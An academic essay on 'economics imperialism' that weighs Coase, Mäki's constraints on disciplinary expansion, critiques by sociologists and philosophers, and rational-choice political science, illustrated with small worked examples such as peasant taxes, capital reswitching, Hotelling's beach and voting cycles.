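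Coase applied economics to the study of science in the same essay that contains his forecast. He explained the borders between disciplines by competition, as he would explain which activities a firm takes on. In his account, scholars widen their range of questions when they benefit from doing so, and one group can gain market share from another. Historians and sociologists of science already studied such things, so Coase was moving into other scholars' territory, which he expected others to fail at.

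Coase wasn't quite inconsistent, since he had always allowed that simple economic ideas are useful outside economics, he used no formal model, and he knew academic life from the inside. But academic success has no price, and Coase admits that it is hard to tell which discipline is succeeding when different people are satisfied with different answers. By his own argument, then, he was working without the measuring rod of money, and his forecast deserves little confidence.

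### Questions that drop out

Coase assumed that the specialists would still be there to learn the economists' tools. Hirsch, Michaels and Friedman (1987), three sociologists at Chicago, worried that their colleagues would instead give up what they knew. Sociologists had begun to admire economics as a model of what a science should be, and *"Dirty hands" versus "clean models"* urged them to be careful.

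In this account, economists have clean models. They start from fixed assumptions about rational, self-interested individuals, use few variables, deduce predictions and mostly rely on data other people collected. Sociologists have dirty hands because they collect their own data, accept messy results and treat people's values as something to investigate. Its three authors admit that this contrast is oversimplified. The sociologist Marion Fourcade, more harshly, says that sociologists have long used economics as a straw man and that the slogan about dirty hands is part of the ritual.

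The contrast does show one way knowledge gets lost. An economist who assumes that preferences are fixed can't ask why they change. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of company boards. Managers on a board may have much power or little, and so may outside directors, which makes four possibilities. They say economists consider only the one in which neither group has much power because the market disciplines both. On that view, it hardly matters who sits on a board, so there is no reason to find out. The sociologists grant that this is sometimes true, but other scholars had theories for the other three possibilities.

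Their main example is a dispute about peasants. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), James Scott argued that people who live close to starvation put safety before profit. They avoid risky new crops, help neighbours who may later have to help them, and judge a tax by how much it leaves them. Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* that peasants try to maximize profit like everybody else. They protect themselves with their own savings and want taxes that let them keep whatever extra they grow.

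Suppose a household needs 100 sacks of rice a year, and good and bad years alternate.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 160 | 110 |
| Left after a tax of 20 every year | 140 | 90 |
| Left after a tax of 50 in good years only | 110 | 110 |

The tax of 20 takes less on average, but it leaves the household hungry every other year. Scott's peasants would rather pay 50 in good years, while Popkin's would choose the tax of 20 and save ten sacks for the bad year. Both choices are sensible, and which is better depends on whether rice can be stored for a year in that village without rotting or being stolen. A visitor could find this out in an afternoon, but someone who has already assumed that peasants save has no reason to check.

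Hirsch and colleagues concede that Scott's account also rests on individual calculation, since his peasants share to survive. So an economist could model Scott's village without giving up the assumption of rationality. The fault would then lie less in the tool than in the habit of starting with the version that needs the fewest facts.

Lazear would reply that disciplines can divide the labour, with sociologists identifying the issues and economists answering them. This works if the economist answers the question the sociologist asked. But if a sociologist asks why peasants came to regard a certain tax as unjust, and passes the question to an economist, the economist may instead answer which tax costs the peasants least. Hirsch and colleagues therefore want each discipline to understand how the other poses its questions and judges its results. This is slower than dividing the work, but someone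 is more likely to notice when the question has changed.

### Evidence that nobody uses

Newcomers to a field may also reject kinds of evidence that its specialists use. Donohue notes in *Law and Economics* that scholars of law and society often base their research mainly on surveys, while economists prefer to look only at what people do. Economists have a point, since people may say one thing and do another. But a survey might show why someone obeyed a law, which behaviour alone often can't.

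Hirsch and colleagues report that the economist Wassily Leontief counted the articles published in the *American Economic Review* between 1977 and 1981 and found that 54 percent contained mathematical models without any data, while only half of one percent analysed data their authors had generated. These figures are old, and they don't show that economists ignored data other people had gathered. In *The Historical Logic of Economics Imperialism* (2007), Ben Fine notes that the prominent economists Robert Solow and Partha Dasgupta deny that formal theory has lost touch with the world, arguing that economists increasingly combine it with empirical work. Fine is not reassured, because economists can run statistics on data without learning how the data were collected or what they leave out.

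A model's users may also find ways to keep awkward evidence from counting. Hirsch and colleagues borrow an example from Charles Wilber and Kenneth Jameson, two critics of free-market economics. Some economists had argued that higher taxes reduce investment. Between 1948 and 1980 tax rates and regulation increased in the United States, while investment stayed stable or rose slightly. Defenders then said that investment would eventually fall if taxes went high enough. That is probably true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one they started with. (The original claim might also survive, if other changes were pushing investment up at the same time.)

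The philosopher John Dupré's *Against Scientific Imperialism* (1994) discusses a case where the missing evidence could reverse the conclusion. Posner and the economist Tomas Philipson wrote a book about the spread of HIV that treats risky sex as a trade in which each person weighs the pleasure against the risk of infection. People who learn they are already infected no longer face that risk, so voluntary testing might spread the disease. Philipson and Posner acknowledge that some people are altruists who would mind infecting a partner, and that the overall effect is an empirical question. But Dupré says they strongly incline to the view that testing does harm.

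A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on the altruists. Suppose that one person in ten is infected, and that untested people assume they face the same odds themselves. Let C be how much a person would mind becoming infected, a how much they would mind infecting a partner, and t the chance that the virus passes from an infected person to an uninfected one. The expected cost of an encounter for an untested person is

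(0.9 × 0.1 × t × C) + (0.1 × 0.9 × t × a) = 0.09t(C + a).

After a positive test, only the partner is at risk, and the expected loss is 0.9ta. This is higher than before if a is more than C/9, so a positive test makes people more careful if they mind infecting a partner more than a ninth as much as catching the virus themselves.

That doesn't seem a lot to ask of people, but the mathematics can't show whether they meet it. Researchers can find out by following patients after a test. Dupré objects that economists treat morality as one more taste, like a taste for oysters, and that in practice they nearly always assume self-interest matters far more. The algebra supports his second objection, since the model allows for altruism but its conclusion depends on how much the modeller assumes.

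### Posts and training

Knowledge that isn't in any model survives only if someone teaches it. Fine cites a survey, reported by the historian of economics Mark Blaug, in which graduate students at elite universities showed little interest in the real world and more in perfecting their techniques. Dasgupta has defended training economists without the classic works of economics, arguing that physicists don't read James Clerk Maxwell either. The comparison works if the new theory contains everything useful in the old books, which is less likely when the institutions a subject studies keep changing.

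Hirsch and colleagues suggest why appointments might go to people who use formal tools. They argue that government officials like clean models because an economist with a few firm assumptions can always give an answer, while sociologists tend to hedge. This is plausible, but they offer no figures on appointments. Fine suspects that economics became more technical largely because American university departments were expanding rapidly around a core of shared methods, and he says that someone still needs to study the appointments and courses in detail. The critics therefore have less evidence for their claims about appointments than for their claims about questions and data.

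Training may also change the people who receive it. Dupré cites an experiment in which the economist Robert Frank and his colleagues tested how cooperative students were before and after an introductory course. Microeconomics students became markedly less cooperative, while astronomy students became slightly more so. This gives some support to Dupré's view that theories of human behaviour can alter the behaviour they describe, though students who chose economics might have changed this way without the course.

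### Is the formalism as rigorous as advertised?

Most critics concede that economics is rigorous but object to what it gives up for that rigor. Fine disputes the rigor itself. Some of his reasons are weak. He says that economists use only a narrow range of mathematics, mostly calculus and statistics, but a simple proof can be valid. He also argues from Russell's paradox, a contradiction in early set theory, that a theory built up from individuals can't account for institutions or the state. One commentator answered that neither bridges nor economic theories fall down because of the philosophical foundations of mathematics, which seems right.

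His better charge is that economists state the limits of a result and then carry on as though they had not. He mentions a dispute about capital that began in Cambridge. Economists often write a country's output as a function of the amount of labour and the amount of capital it uses. They also expect firms to choose methods that use more capital when interest rates fall. Paul Samuelson's discussion of the dispute in 1966 included an example along these lines. Method A needs 7 units of labour two years before the product is ready. Method B needs 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. At an interest rate r, and with a wage of 1, they cost

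A: 7(1 + r)²

B: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r).

Production method A is cheaper than method B when the interest rate is below 50 percent, B is cheaper between 50 and 100 percent, and A is cheaper again above 100 percent. The rates are extreme only to keep the numbers simple. As the rate falls, firms switch from A to B and then back to A. A would therefore have to use both less capital than B and more, so the idea of a single "amount of capital" does not hold.

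Samuelson accepted the point and told his colleagues that "scholars are not born to live an easy existence", but economists kept using these functions. They can say that such switches are rare and that the functions are good enough approximations. That may be true, but it is a claim about actual industries, and checking a derivation can't establish it.

Coase's own theorem is an even better example for Fine, although Fine doesn't use it. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to a laundry, and a filter would cost $60. If bargaining is free, someone will install the filter whatever the law says. If the factory is liable for the damage, it will buy the filter, and if not, the laundry will. But if reaching an agreement costs $50, the laundry won't pay $110 to avoid $100 of damage, so the filter goes in only if the law makes the factory liable. Cameron describes Coase's disappointment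 that economists endlessly discussed the case of free bargaining, which he had introduced only as background to the case where bargaining is costly. His work on real institutions attracted much less attention than the portable theorem.

### Bad explanations and displaced specialists

Dupré objects mainly to bad explanations. He does not mind economists who, as he puts it, set up embassies in foreign countries and offer advice, and he allows that their hypotheses may be worth testing. He complains that economists bring a whole method with them, and that the mathematics makes it hard to see how odd the assumptions are. Becker's chapter on monogamy and polygamy begins by assuming that all men are identical and all women are identical, and it lets the number of wives vary continuously rather than in whole numbers. Becker relaxes some of this later, and every model has to start with simplifications.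 Still, a reader who skims the equations for the conclusions, as Dupré believes even economists do, will not learn which conclusions depend on these assumptions.

Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh replied to Dupré in 2009 that he had not justified calling such science imperialist, since a poor explanation is a fault in any discipline. They suggested that the label could be justified if the newcomers stop a field from making progress it would otherwise have made, or stop its scholars from expressing important values. They thought this second concern was most pressing in the human sciences, where the choice of terms can affect what people notice. An economist who writes that parents "consume" children may predict birth rates well but make it harder to discuss what parents owe their children.

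Both of these complaints can hold even when the newcomers' explanation is good. Suppose Popkin is right about most villages, and universities therefore hire only people trained to think as he does. Then nobody is left who would notice the villages where rice doesn't keep. Showing that displacement did harm is much harder than showing that an explanation is bad, because critics can test an explanation against the facts but have to estimate what the missing specialists would have discovered. Specialists can also abuse the argument, because any group whose work has stopped being useful can claim to be about to discover something.

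Hirsch and colleagues do not ask sociologists to give up models. They write that pure elegance leads to sterility, and that people who refuse to go beyond their data end up with mere narrative. They prefer "dirty hands" because they judge that social science in 1987 already had too much elegance, so their preference could reasonably change if the balance did.

Coase worried more about what expansion would do to economics. According to Posner, Coase thought economists were abandoning their own subject for easy victories over weaker disciplines. An economist who spends a career on marriage has less time to study banks, and Coase thought economists still had a great deal to learn about the institutions that make up the economic system.

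## The view that expansion is justified only under conditions

Mäki accepts expansion under three constraints, whereas Coase wanted economists to spend their time on the economic system. Mäki reasons that science tries to explain many kinds of facts with few principles, and researchers can find out how far a principle reaches only by trying it as widely as possible. Whether sociologists or economists studied a subject first has no bearing on whether the principle holds there. But economists should find a real connection between the facts the principle already explains and the new ones, the new facts should matter enough, and economists should be no more confident than their evidence allows.

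William Whewell, who prized consilience, thought that a theory's wide reach nearly proved it true. He knew of no false hypothesis that had explained a class of facts its inventors didn't have in mind. Mäki calls this an exaggeration, and Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation shows why. It explains both the fall of an apple and the motion of the planets, and Amadae (2018), in *Economics Imperialism Reconsidered*, cites it as an expansion that no credible philosopher of science would denounce. But it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and physicists eventually replaced it with Einstein's theory. Its reach was good evidence that Newton had discovered something, but not that his theory was exactly right.

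The philosopher Margaret Morrison doubts that a theory's reach is evidence for it. *Economics Imperialism and Solution Concepts in Political Science* (Kuorikoski and Lehtinen 2010) reports that she studied major unifications in physics and biology and found that scientists accepted the new theories because of experiments or convenient mathematics, not because the theories unified anything. What persuaded scientists doesn't settle what ought to persuade them, but her finding does mean that economists can't simply appeal to the history of physics.

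### The same equations or the same causes

A weight bobbing on a spring and a current flowing back and forth in an electric circuit obey equations of the same form:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0

In the spring equation, x is the weight's distance from its resting point, m is its mass, c is the friction and k is the spring's stiffness. In the circuit equation, q is the stored charge, and L, R and C describe the coil, the resistor and the capacitor. Anyone who has solved one equation can solve the other by changing the letters. This is *derivational unification*, which means deriving many kinds of conclusion from one small set of premises or one pattern of argument. But the two systems behave alike for different reasons. A coil resists changes in current because of its magnetic field, while a weight resists changes in speed because of its mass.

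*Ontological unification* means showing that seemingly different phenomena come from the same entities, causes or mechanisms. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen give the example of light and electromagnetism. In the 1860s Maxwell worked out how fast electric and magnetic disturbances should travel. In modern notation the speed is 1/√(μ₀ε₀), and both constants come from measurements of electricity and magnetism. The result is about 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light, so Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

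The difference affects whether a discovery about one thing applies to another. Once physicists knew that light was an electromagnetic wave, anything they learned about electromagnetic waves in general also applied to light. But an engineer who discovers that steel springs weaken with age has learned nothing about capacitors.

When Becker compared jobs and marriages, he claimed that both last for the same reason, not just that the same equation describes them. If he was right, evidence about jobs bears on marriages. But if marriages, unlike jobs, last only because the fragile ones end early, that evidence doesn't apply to marriages, even though the same equation still fits both.

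Mäki holds that ontological unification justifies an expansion and that derivational unification alone does not. If economists have the derivations but nobody yet knows whether the phenomena share a cause, he advises suspending judgement. If there is good reason to think they don't, he advises rejecting the expansion. He reads Coase's doubts about fields without money as a judgement of this kind.

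This preference comes from Mäki's realism. As Lehtinen explains in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, Mäki regards theories as attempts to describe the world, not just as devices for deriving conclusions. His main example of the opposite view is Aumann, who judged utility maximization by what it ties together. More surprisingly, Mäki finds support in Milton Friedman, whose 1953 essay is famous for arguing that unrealistic assumptions don't matter if the predictions are good. But Friedman also wrote there that science looks behind diverse appearances for "a more fundamental and relatively simple structure".

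Lehtinen repeats a comparison by the philosopher Daniel Hausman that supports Mäki's view. The owner of a car that runs smoothly needn't know much about the engine, but when the car breaks down, somebody has to look under the hood. A model is more likely to break down in a new field than in the one its builders knew, so the people who move it there have more need to know how it works.

Economists also rely on derivational unification within economics. Dow (2022), in *Unification and Pluralism in Economics*, discusses Wade Hands's observation that Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis*, which did much to unify modern economics, combined derivational unification with several kinds of explanation. So an economist who applies consumer theory to politics may be exporting a theory whose unity was already partly mathematical.

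### Counting kinds of fact

Suppose an older theory explains three kinds of facts, F1, F2 and F3, and a newcomer's theory explains four, F2, F3, F4 and F5. The newcomer's theory explains more kinds but does not explain F1. Mäki contrasts famines and revolutions with tooth brushing and dish washing, and we can illustrate the effect of this contrast by giving each kind of fact an invented weight for its importance.

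| | Importance | Older theory | Newcomer's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: revolutions | 10 | explains | |
| F2: strikes | 3 | explains | explains |
| F3: voting | 3 | explains | explains |
| F4: dish washing | 1 | | explains |
| F5: tooth brushing | 1 | | explains |
| Total importance explained | | 16 | 8 |

Both theories explain strikes and voting, so these don't affect the comparison. The newcomer's theory is better only if dish washing and tooth brushing together matter more than revolutions.

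If the newcomer's theory also explains F1, no weighing is necessary, because it covers everything the older theory did and more. But Mäki says that economics usually expands without absorbing the earlier theories about the same territory. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied firms and contracts, called economics "incredibly elastic" and said that economists find a way to embrace a concept once they understand its economic content. This elasticity lets economists add new kinds of facts quickly, but F1 may stay unexplained.

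Simple counting has another defect, which Mäki doesn't mention. The result depends on how finely people divide the kinds of fact. An economist who treats brushing in the morning and brushing at night as separate subjects has gained a kind of fact without learning anything. Weighting the kinds by importance avoids this problem, since dividing a subject in two also divides its importance.

But somebody has to choose the weights, and Mäki leaves open whether it should be the researcher, the profession, the bodies that fund research or the voters. Economists can't settle this with their own theory, because it takes people's values as given. Becker did not think economists had chosen the most important questions. In an interview with the sociologist Richard Swedberg, he said that sociologists are more willing to discuss the big questions, though they make slow progress, and that economics may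 have advanced faster partly because most economists ask narrow questions.

People have to make this comparison only when they can't keep both theories. A university with enough money can employ a historian of revolutions and an economist of housework, who together explain all five kinds of facts. So the constraint applies more to academic jobs, funding and displacement than to whether economists may study housework.

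### Why tests seldom refute

A city doubles the fine for travelling on buses without a ticket, and an economist predicts less fare-dodging. The prediction depends on the hypothesis that passengers weigh the expected fine against the fare. It also depends on *auxiliary assumptions*, the further claims needed to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. In this case, the economist assumes that passengers have heard about the new fine, that inspectors check as often as before, and that the city still measures fare-dodging as accurately.

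If fare-dodging doesn't fall, at least one of the four claims is false, but the result doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. It arises in every science, but Mäki thinks it is especially severe in social science, where researchers can't control most of their auxiliary assumptions.

A calculation shows how much control matters. Suppose the economist was 80 percent sure of the hypothesis and of each of the three auxiliary assumptions, that the four claims are independent, and that the prediction comes true only if all of them hold. After the prediction fails, the economist should still be about 66 percent sure of the hypothesis. But if the economist had been 99 percent sure of each auxiliary assumption, as a physicist might be in a well-run laboratory, confidence in the hypothesis should have dropped to about 11 percent.

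The economist might reply that passengers hadn't heard about the fine. This could well be true, and someone could check by asking them. The problem arises when economists adjust an assumption to fit the result and nobody checks the assumption. Mäki reports that critics such as the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro accuse expansionist researchers of doing this often. A successful prediction is ambiguous too, since fare-dodging might have fallen because inspectors happened to check more often that month.

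Becker told Swedberg that he starts by assuming that behaviour is rational and then looks for behaviour he can't explain that way. He seldom found decisive evidence against rationality, because the concept is "pretty flexible" and data are often limited. Others, he said, start with less confidence in rationality and ask whether another interpretation fits better. Mäki admires Becker's candour and doesn't ask him to give up his commitment, which may be a useful way to organize research. But the commitment doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so Mäki thinks economists should admit that they may be wrong and stay open to criticism from other disciplines.

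In practice, a discipline can be modest in this way only if researchers from rival disciplines study the same questions. A criminologist who has interviewed fare-dodgers, for example, is more likely than the economist to know whether they had heard about the fine.

### Newcomers who shut out their rivals

Mäki calls one kind of expansion "economics imperialism*", with an asterisk, and says people should resist it under all circumstances. In this version, economists move into another discipline's territory, present their own theories and methods as superior, and exclude rival approaches from consideration. Mäki thinks opponents of economics imperialism often have this version in mind, while defenders mean the more innocent version, so the two sides may be arguing about different things.

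Mäki thinks Lazear comes close to being a pure example of imperialism with an asterisk, but falls short because he leaves other disciplines some work to do. Lazear calls economics scientific because economists state refutable theories and revise them in the light of evidence. Mäki replies that this is an old schoolbook picture of science, and that economists' theories are rarely strictly refutable. He agrees that abstraction is a powerful tool, but points out that it also loosens the connection between a theory and the evidence. Lazear concedes that economists' models sometimes leave out the essence of a problem, and Mäki asks him to lower his confidence accordingly.

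This criticism is fair, but Lazear could accept it without changing any of his models. He would find it harder to accept the rule against shutting out rivals, since he counts it as a success when economists drive other scholars out of a field. If those scholars were the ones checking the auxiliary assumptions, economists could more easily keep a bad theory.

Mäki later added a fourth, institutional constraint in *Scientific Imperialism*. Newcomers should win by open argument, not by their discipline's prestige, and they should withdraw if their explanations fail. He also pointed out that specialists sometimes hold a monopoly of their own. If everyone who appoints criminologists believes that punishment has no effect on crime, an uninvited economist may be the only person willing to test that belief. The rule against excluding rivals therefore protects newcomers as well as specialists.

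### What political science took from economics

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen test Mäki's ontological constraint on rational-choice political science, the branch that studies politics with economists' methods. This branch's most distinctive import is the solution concept. In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect that player to do. Rationality alone usually doesn't end this regress. A solution concept ends it by requiring the players' choices to fit together in a specified way. Nash equilibrium, the most common one, requires that no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

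Their clearest example of what economics and politics share is a model that Harold Hotelling published in 1929. In a popular version, two ice-cream sellers share a beach 100 metres long. Bathers are spread evenly along it and buy from the nearer seller. If one seller stands at 30 metres and the other at 60, they serve 45 and 55 percent of the bathers. The seller at 30 can get almost 60 percent by moving to 59. The other seller then has a reason to move too, and they reach a Nash equilibrium only when both stand in the middle, where each serves half the bathers.

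If the beach stands for the political scale from left to right and the bathers stand for voters, the model predicts that two candidates will both move to the centre. The sellers want money, while one candidate may want power and the other may want to help the poor, but the model assumes only that each wants as many customers or votes as possible.

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen express this by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. Thick rationality means pursuing one's own interest, so attributing it to people is a claim about what causes their behaviour. Thin rationality means only that a person's choices are consistent, whatever the motive. If economics and politics had a common cause, self-interest would be the obvious candidate.

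Self-interest doesn't explain well why people vote. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election and would gain $10,000 from the right result. The expected gain from voting is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify the walk to the polling station. Anthony Downs raised this problem in 1957, and political scientists have argued about it ever since. But someone who votes out of duty can have consistent preferences, so turnout is a puzzle only for thick rationality, which assumes that people are self-interested.

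### A majority that goes round in circles

Much of voting theory requires only thin rationality. Suppose three members of a town council have to choose between a park, a school and a road.

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park | school | road |
| Ben | school | road | park |
| Carla | road | park | school |

Ana and Carla prefer the park to the school, so the park beats the school by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer the school to the road, so the school beats the road. But Ben and Carla prefer the road to the park, so the road beats the park. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

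Whichever option the council chooses, two members would rather have another one. The core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on, is therefore empty, so the council has no equilibrium in this sense. If members vote by their true preferences, the chair can get any result by choosing the order of votes. To get the school, for example, the chair first holds a vote between the road and the park, which the road wins, and then one between the road and the school.

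The example shows that majority voting may fail to produce a stable choice, without assuming anything about the members' motives. Ana may want the park for her own children or for her neighbours' children, and the result is the same.

Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that such cycles can spread widely. When there is no equilibrium and options vary in several ways at once, as budgets do, some series of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Yet actual legislatures don't cycle through every possible budget, and Gordon Tullock asked in 1981, "Why so much stability?"

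Some political scientists answered that real voters' preferences seldom form cycles, and others that procedural rules prevent cycles from showing. If the council may not reconsider a rejected option, it will finish after two votes. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen cite a study of the American Continental Congress of 1774 to 1789, which had few such rules and kept reopening the question of where it should meet. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because it concerns one assembly and one question, and the members might have kept returning to that question for other reasons.

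Economists use general equilibrium theory in a similar way. The theory is about whether supply could equal demand in every market at once. Economists have proved that this is possible under conditions no actual economy meets, and they explain some institutions by how reality departs from those conditions. For example, they say that people need a state because free markets would supply too little of goods such as street lighting, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay.

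In economics, then, the basic theorems show that an equilibrium exists, while in politics they tend to show that there isn't one. Taken literally, these results would mean that markets settle while parliaments don't. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen conclude that the two fields share research heuristics, or habits of inquiry, rather than a common cause. Researchers in both begin with a model that has few institutions, ask whether it has an equilibrium, and use the answer to decide what to ask about real institutions. They also concentrate on institutions with similar structures, in which people who want different things make choices that affect one another.

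### Too strict or too easy

This finding creates a dilemma for Mäki. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think his ontological constraint is too strict if it requires the old and new subjects to have the same underlying causes, because it could then rule out a model merely for lacking a common cause. The voting cycle result, for example, still holds if Ana turns out to be generous. If a model does assume self-interest and people aren't selfish, the constraint amounts only to a rule against using false theories, which researchers already knew to avoid.

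If the constraint requires only a similar structure, voting and markets satisfy it, because it makes sense to ask whether either could be in equilibrium. But Kuorikoski and Lehtinen object that the same is true of "pretty much everything else under the sun", so the constraint would exclude nothing. They would rather ask whether studying these structures leads to a productive line of research that matters to society, and whether actual political systems have them.

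They also mention a formula that shows how little a structural similarity can prove. Economists add up the squares of firms' market shares to measure how concentrated an industry is. Political scientists use the same sum to measure how concentrated the vote is among parties, and biologists use it to measure the diversity of species. Four equal shares give 0.25 in every case. The formula measures the same thing each time, but it doesn't follow that firms, parties and species have anything to do with one another.

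The dilemma is less complete than it looks, because a structural requirement can be more specific. Hotelling's result depends on having two competitors. If three sellers stand together in the middle of the beach, each serves a third of the bathers, and one who moves slightly to the side gets nearly half. If they spread out, the outer sellers gain by moving inward until the one between them has almost no customers and jumps outside, so the three never settle. A researcher who takes the model from a two-party country to a three-party one loses the structure that produced the result, even though asking about equilibrium still makes sense in both.

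Kuorikoski and Lehtinen could answer that this, too, is just a rule against applying models where their assumptions fail. They would be right, which leaves Mäki without a special test for newcomers. But his distinction still helps researchers decide what counts as evidence. A study of sellers would be evidence about candidates if the two shared a cause. If they share only the structure of a game, such a study shows at most what follows from that structure, and researchers must separately find out whether candidates are playing the same game.

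Amadae agrees that the spread of rational choice theory has brought only derivational unification, but sees this as a fault because the theory may have spread without improving anyone's understanding. This conclusion is too general. The voting cycle improved understanding by showing that a majority can have inconsistent preferences even when each voter's preferences are consistent, and the theorem didn't need a common cause to show this.

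### Influence in both directions

Davis points out that it isn't always clear which discipline is expanding, because economics has also taken in tools and findings from other disciplines. When behavioural economists use findings from psychology to redesign a pension scheme, one could call this either economics imperialism or psychology imperialism by way of economics. Davis therefore thinks we should judge particular research programmes, not whole disciplines.

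Davis later argued, with Angela Ambrosino and Mario Cedrini, for a stronger version of this history, in which an age of economics imperialism gave way to one of reverse imperialism. Heisse (2024) disputes this in *Whither economics imperialism?*, arguing that we should ask who decides how disciplines are combined. Heisse cites an argument by Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer that behavioural economists mostly keep the old maximization problem and add new terms to it. On this view, economists decided how to use what psychology supplied. That is a good reason to doubt that the direction of influence has reversed, though a borrowed finding can still improve an explanation.

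Davis finds that rivalry within economics makes each of the three constraints harder to meet. Becker explained why women traditionally did most of the housework by assuming that rational spouses specialize in what they do best. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown instead treated marriage as a bargain between people who may want different things. Davis asks how any one program could show that it has found the real mechanism if economists themselves disagree about what goes on in a household.

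The same problem arises with importance. *Freakonomics* applied economic reasoning to the names parents give their children and to cheating by sumo wrestlers. *Nudge*, which drew on psychology, covered pension forms and cafeteria desserts. Davis doubts that anyone can say which set of subjects matters more. Rival programs also make different auxiliary assumptions, for example about whether behaviour in a laboratory is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere, which makes their tests even harder to interpret.

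Davis concludes that the constraints will probably never be met, so no expansion would ever be justified. He finds this result too strong, because a better theory ought to replace a worse one wherever it comes from. He suspects the problem is the idea of constraints. Mäki pictures a discipline that extends its theory as far as it can within limits, much as economists picture a consumer who gets as much satisfaction as a budget allows. But a discipline has many goals, which may conflict and change.

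His alternative borrows the phrase "a dialectic of resistance and accommodation" from Andrew Pickering, who studies the history of science. Researchers push a theory into a new area, meet obstacles, and change the theory or their aims to get round them. The work on voting cycles fits this description well. The theorems suggested chaos, legislatures turned out to be stable, and some political scientists responded by adding procedural rules to their models.

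This better describes how research proceeds, but it doesn't replace the constraints. A defender who invents an excuse after every failed prediction is also accommodating resistance. To tell learning from evasion, someone has to check whether the new assumption is true, as the epistemological constraint requires.

Davis's argument from rivalry is also weaker than he suggests. Economists who disagree about households can test their theories against each other. If spouses pool their income and agree on how to spend it, it shouldn't matter which of them receives a family allowance, but if they bargain, it may matter a good deal. Their disagreement shows only that economists haven't met the constraint yet. Mäki himself says that no actual expansion meets the constraints perfectly, and that people have to judge how far each one falls short.

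### What survives of the constraints

Researchers have used such frameworks to judge particular cases. Mäki and Marchionni (2011), in *Is geographical economics imperializing economic geography?*, asked whether economists' move into the study of space and location was imperialism and whether geographers should resist it, and answered "yes and no". Fernandez Pinto (2016), in *Economics Imperialism in Social Epistemology*, was more critical of economists who study how research communities acquire knowledge, and found good reasons to doubt that their approach was appropriate. The verdict can therefore differ between expansions, though it still depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies the framework.

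The epistemological constraint is the most defensible, and it applies to established disciplines as much as to newcomers. A sociologist who explains away every awkward survey result is as much at fault as an economist who does the same with prices. Newcomers have an additional reason for caution, since they are less likely to know which of their auxiliary assumptions are false. The rule against excluding rivals follows from this, because rivals often know which of those assumptions are false.

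The pragmatic constraint still applies to decisions about funding and academic posts. It gives universities a reason not to close a department that studies famines just because economists can explain more kinds of housework, though it gives nobody a reason to reject a true explanation of dish washing.

Mäki's ontological constraint is too strict as a condition for every expansion, since a model can be useful in two fields that have no cause in common. But it does limit what economists can claim from their record elsewhere. However well their theory of markets explains the price of bread, this supports their theory of marriage only if the causes that make the first theory work in markets also operate in marriages.

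## When false assumptions do harm

Economists who use a theory of markets to study marriage also bring in the theory's false assumptions. Critics have to show that one of these assumptions undermines a particular conclusion, not just that it is false, because every model contains false assumptions, including the models critics prefer.

In his 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that nobody can tell whether false assumptions do harm just by inspecting them. He thought people should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose.

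### Balls, feathers and leaves

Friedman began with falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body dropped from rest falls a distance

s = ½gt²

in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. A compact ball dropped from a roof 64 feet high should therefore land after two seconds, and it very nearly does, although the air around it presses with about 15 pounds on every square inch. Friedman said it was foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero until somebody has dropped something. It is close enough for the ball but not for a feather. The formula also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball reaches a top speed long before it lands.

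He then argued that false assumptions are normal in a good theory. An important theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out almost everything about the things it describes. In his words, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions".

Friedman's other examples all contain the words "as if". The leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf tried to get as much sunlight as it could and knew the physics needed to do so. An expert billiard player makes shots as if working out the angles from formulas. Firms set their prices and output as if they knew all their costs and were maximizing their expected returns. Leaves know no physics and few managers solve the equations, but Friedman thought neither fact counts against the predictions.

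But each of these "as if" claims works for a reason, and that reason may be missing elsewhere. Leaves grow where there is light, so over the years they become denser on the sunny side. If someone parks a truck beside the tree, the leaves won't rearrange themselves by the afternoon, as they would if they really sought sunlight and could move. For firms, Friedman appealed to a kind of natural selection, in which those that stray too far from maximizing profits lose money and eventually close. Couples who choose each other badly may divorce, but no similar process leaves marriage to the people who calculate better.

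Friedman saw part of this problem. He wrote that a statement of where a formula works is an essential part of the hypothesis, and that success with one class of facts supports using a theory on another only to the extent that the two are closely related. He also thought that applying a model takes judgement, which people acquire through experience and can't learn by rote. For example, an economist can treat a chalk mark on a blackboard as a line when it represents a demand curve, but a chalk manufacturer should treat it as a solid. By this standard, an economist new to criminology is still partly an amateur. Friedman's essay defends unrealistic assumptions best where a theory already has a record of good predictions, which a newcomer's theory lacks in the new field.

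### Three things "there is no air" can mean

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traced Friedman's conclusion to his failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. Friedman's own example can illustrate all three.

| Kind of assumption | What "there is no air" means | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Air has no noticeable effect on this ball | The effect is noticeable |
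| Domain | The formula applies only where there is no air | Someone uses it where there is air |
| Heuristic | We leave air out for now, to make the first step easier | Nobody puts it back |

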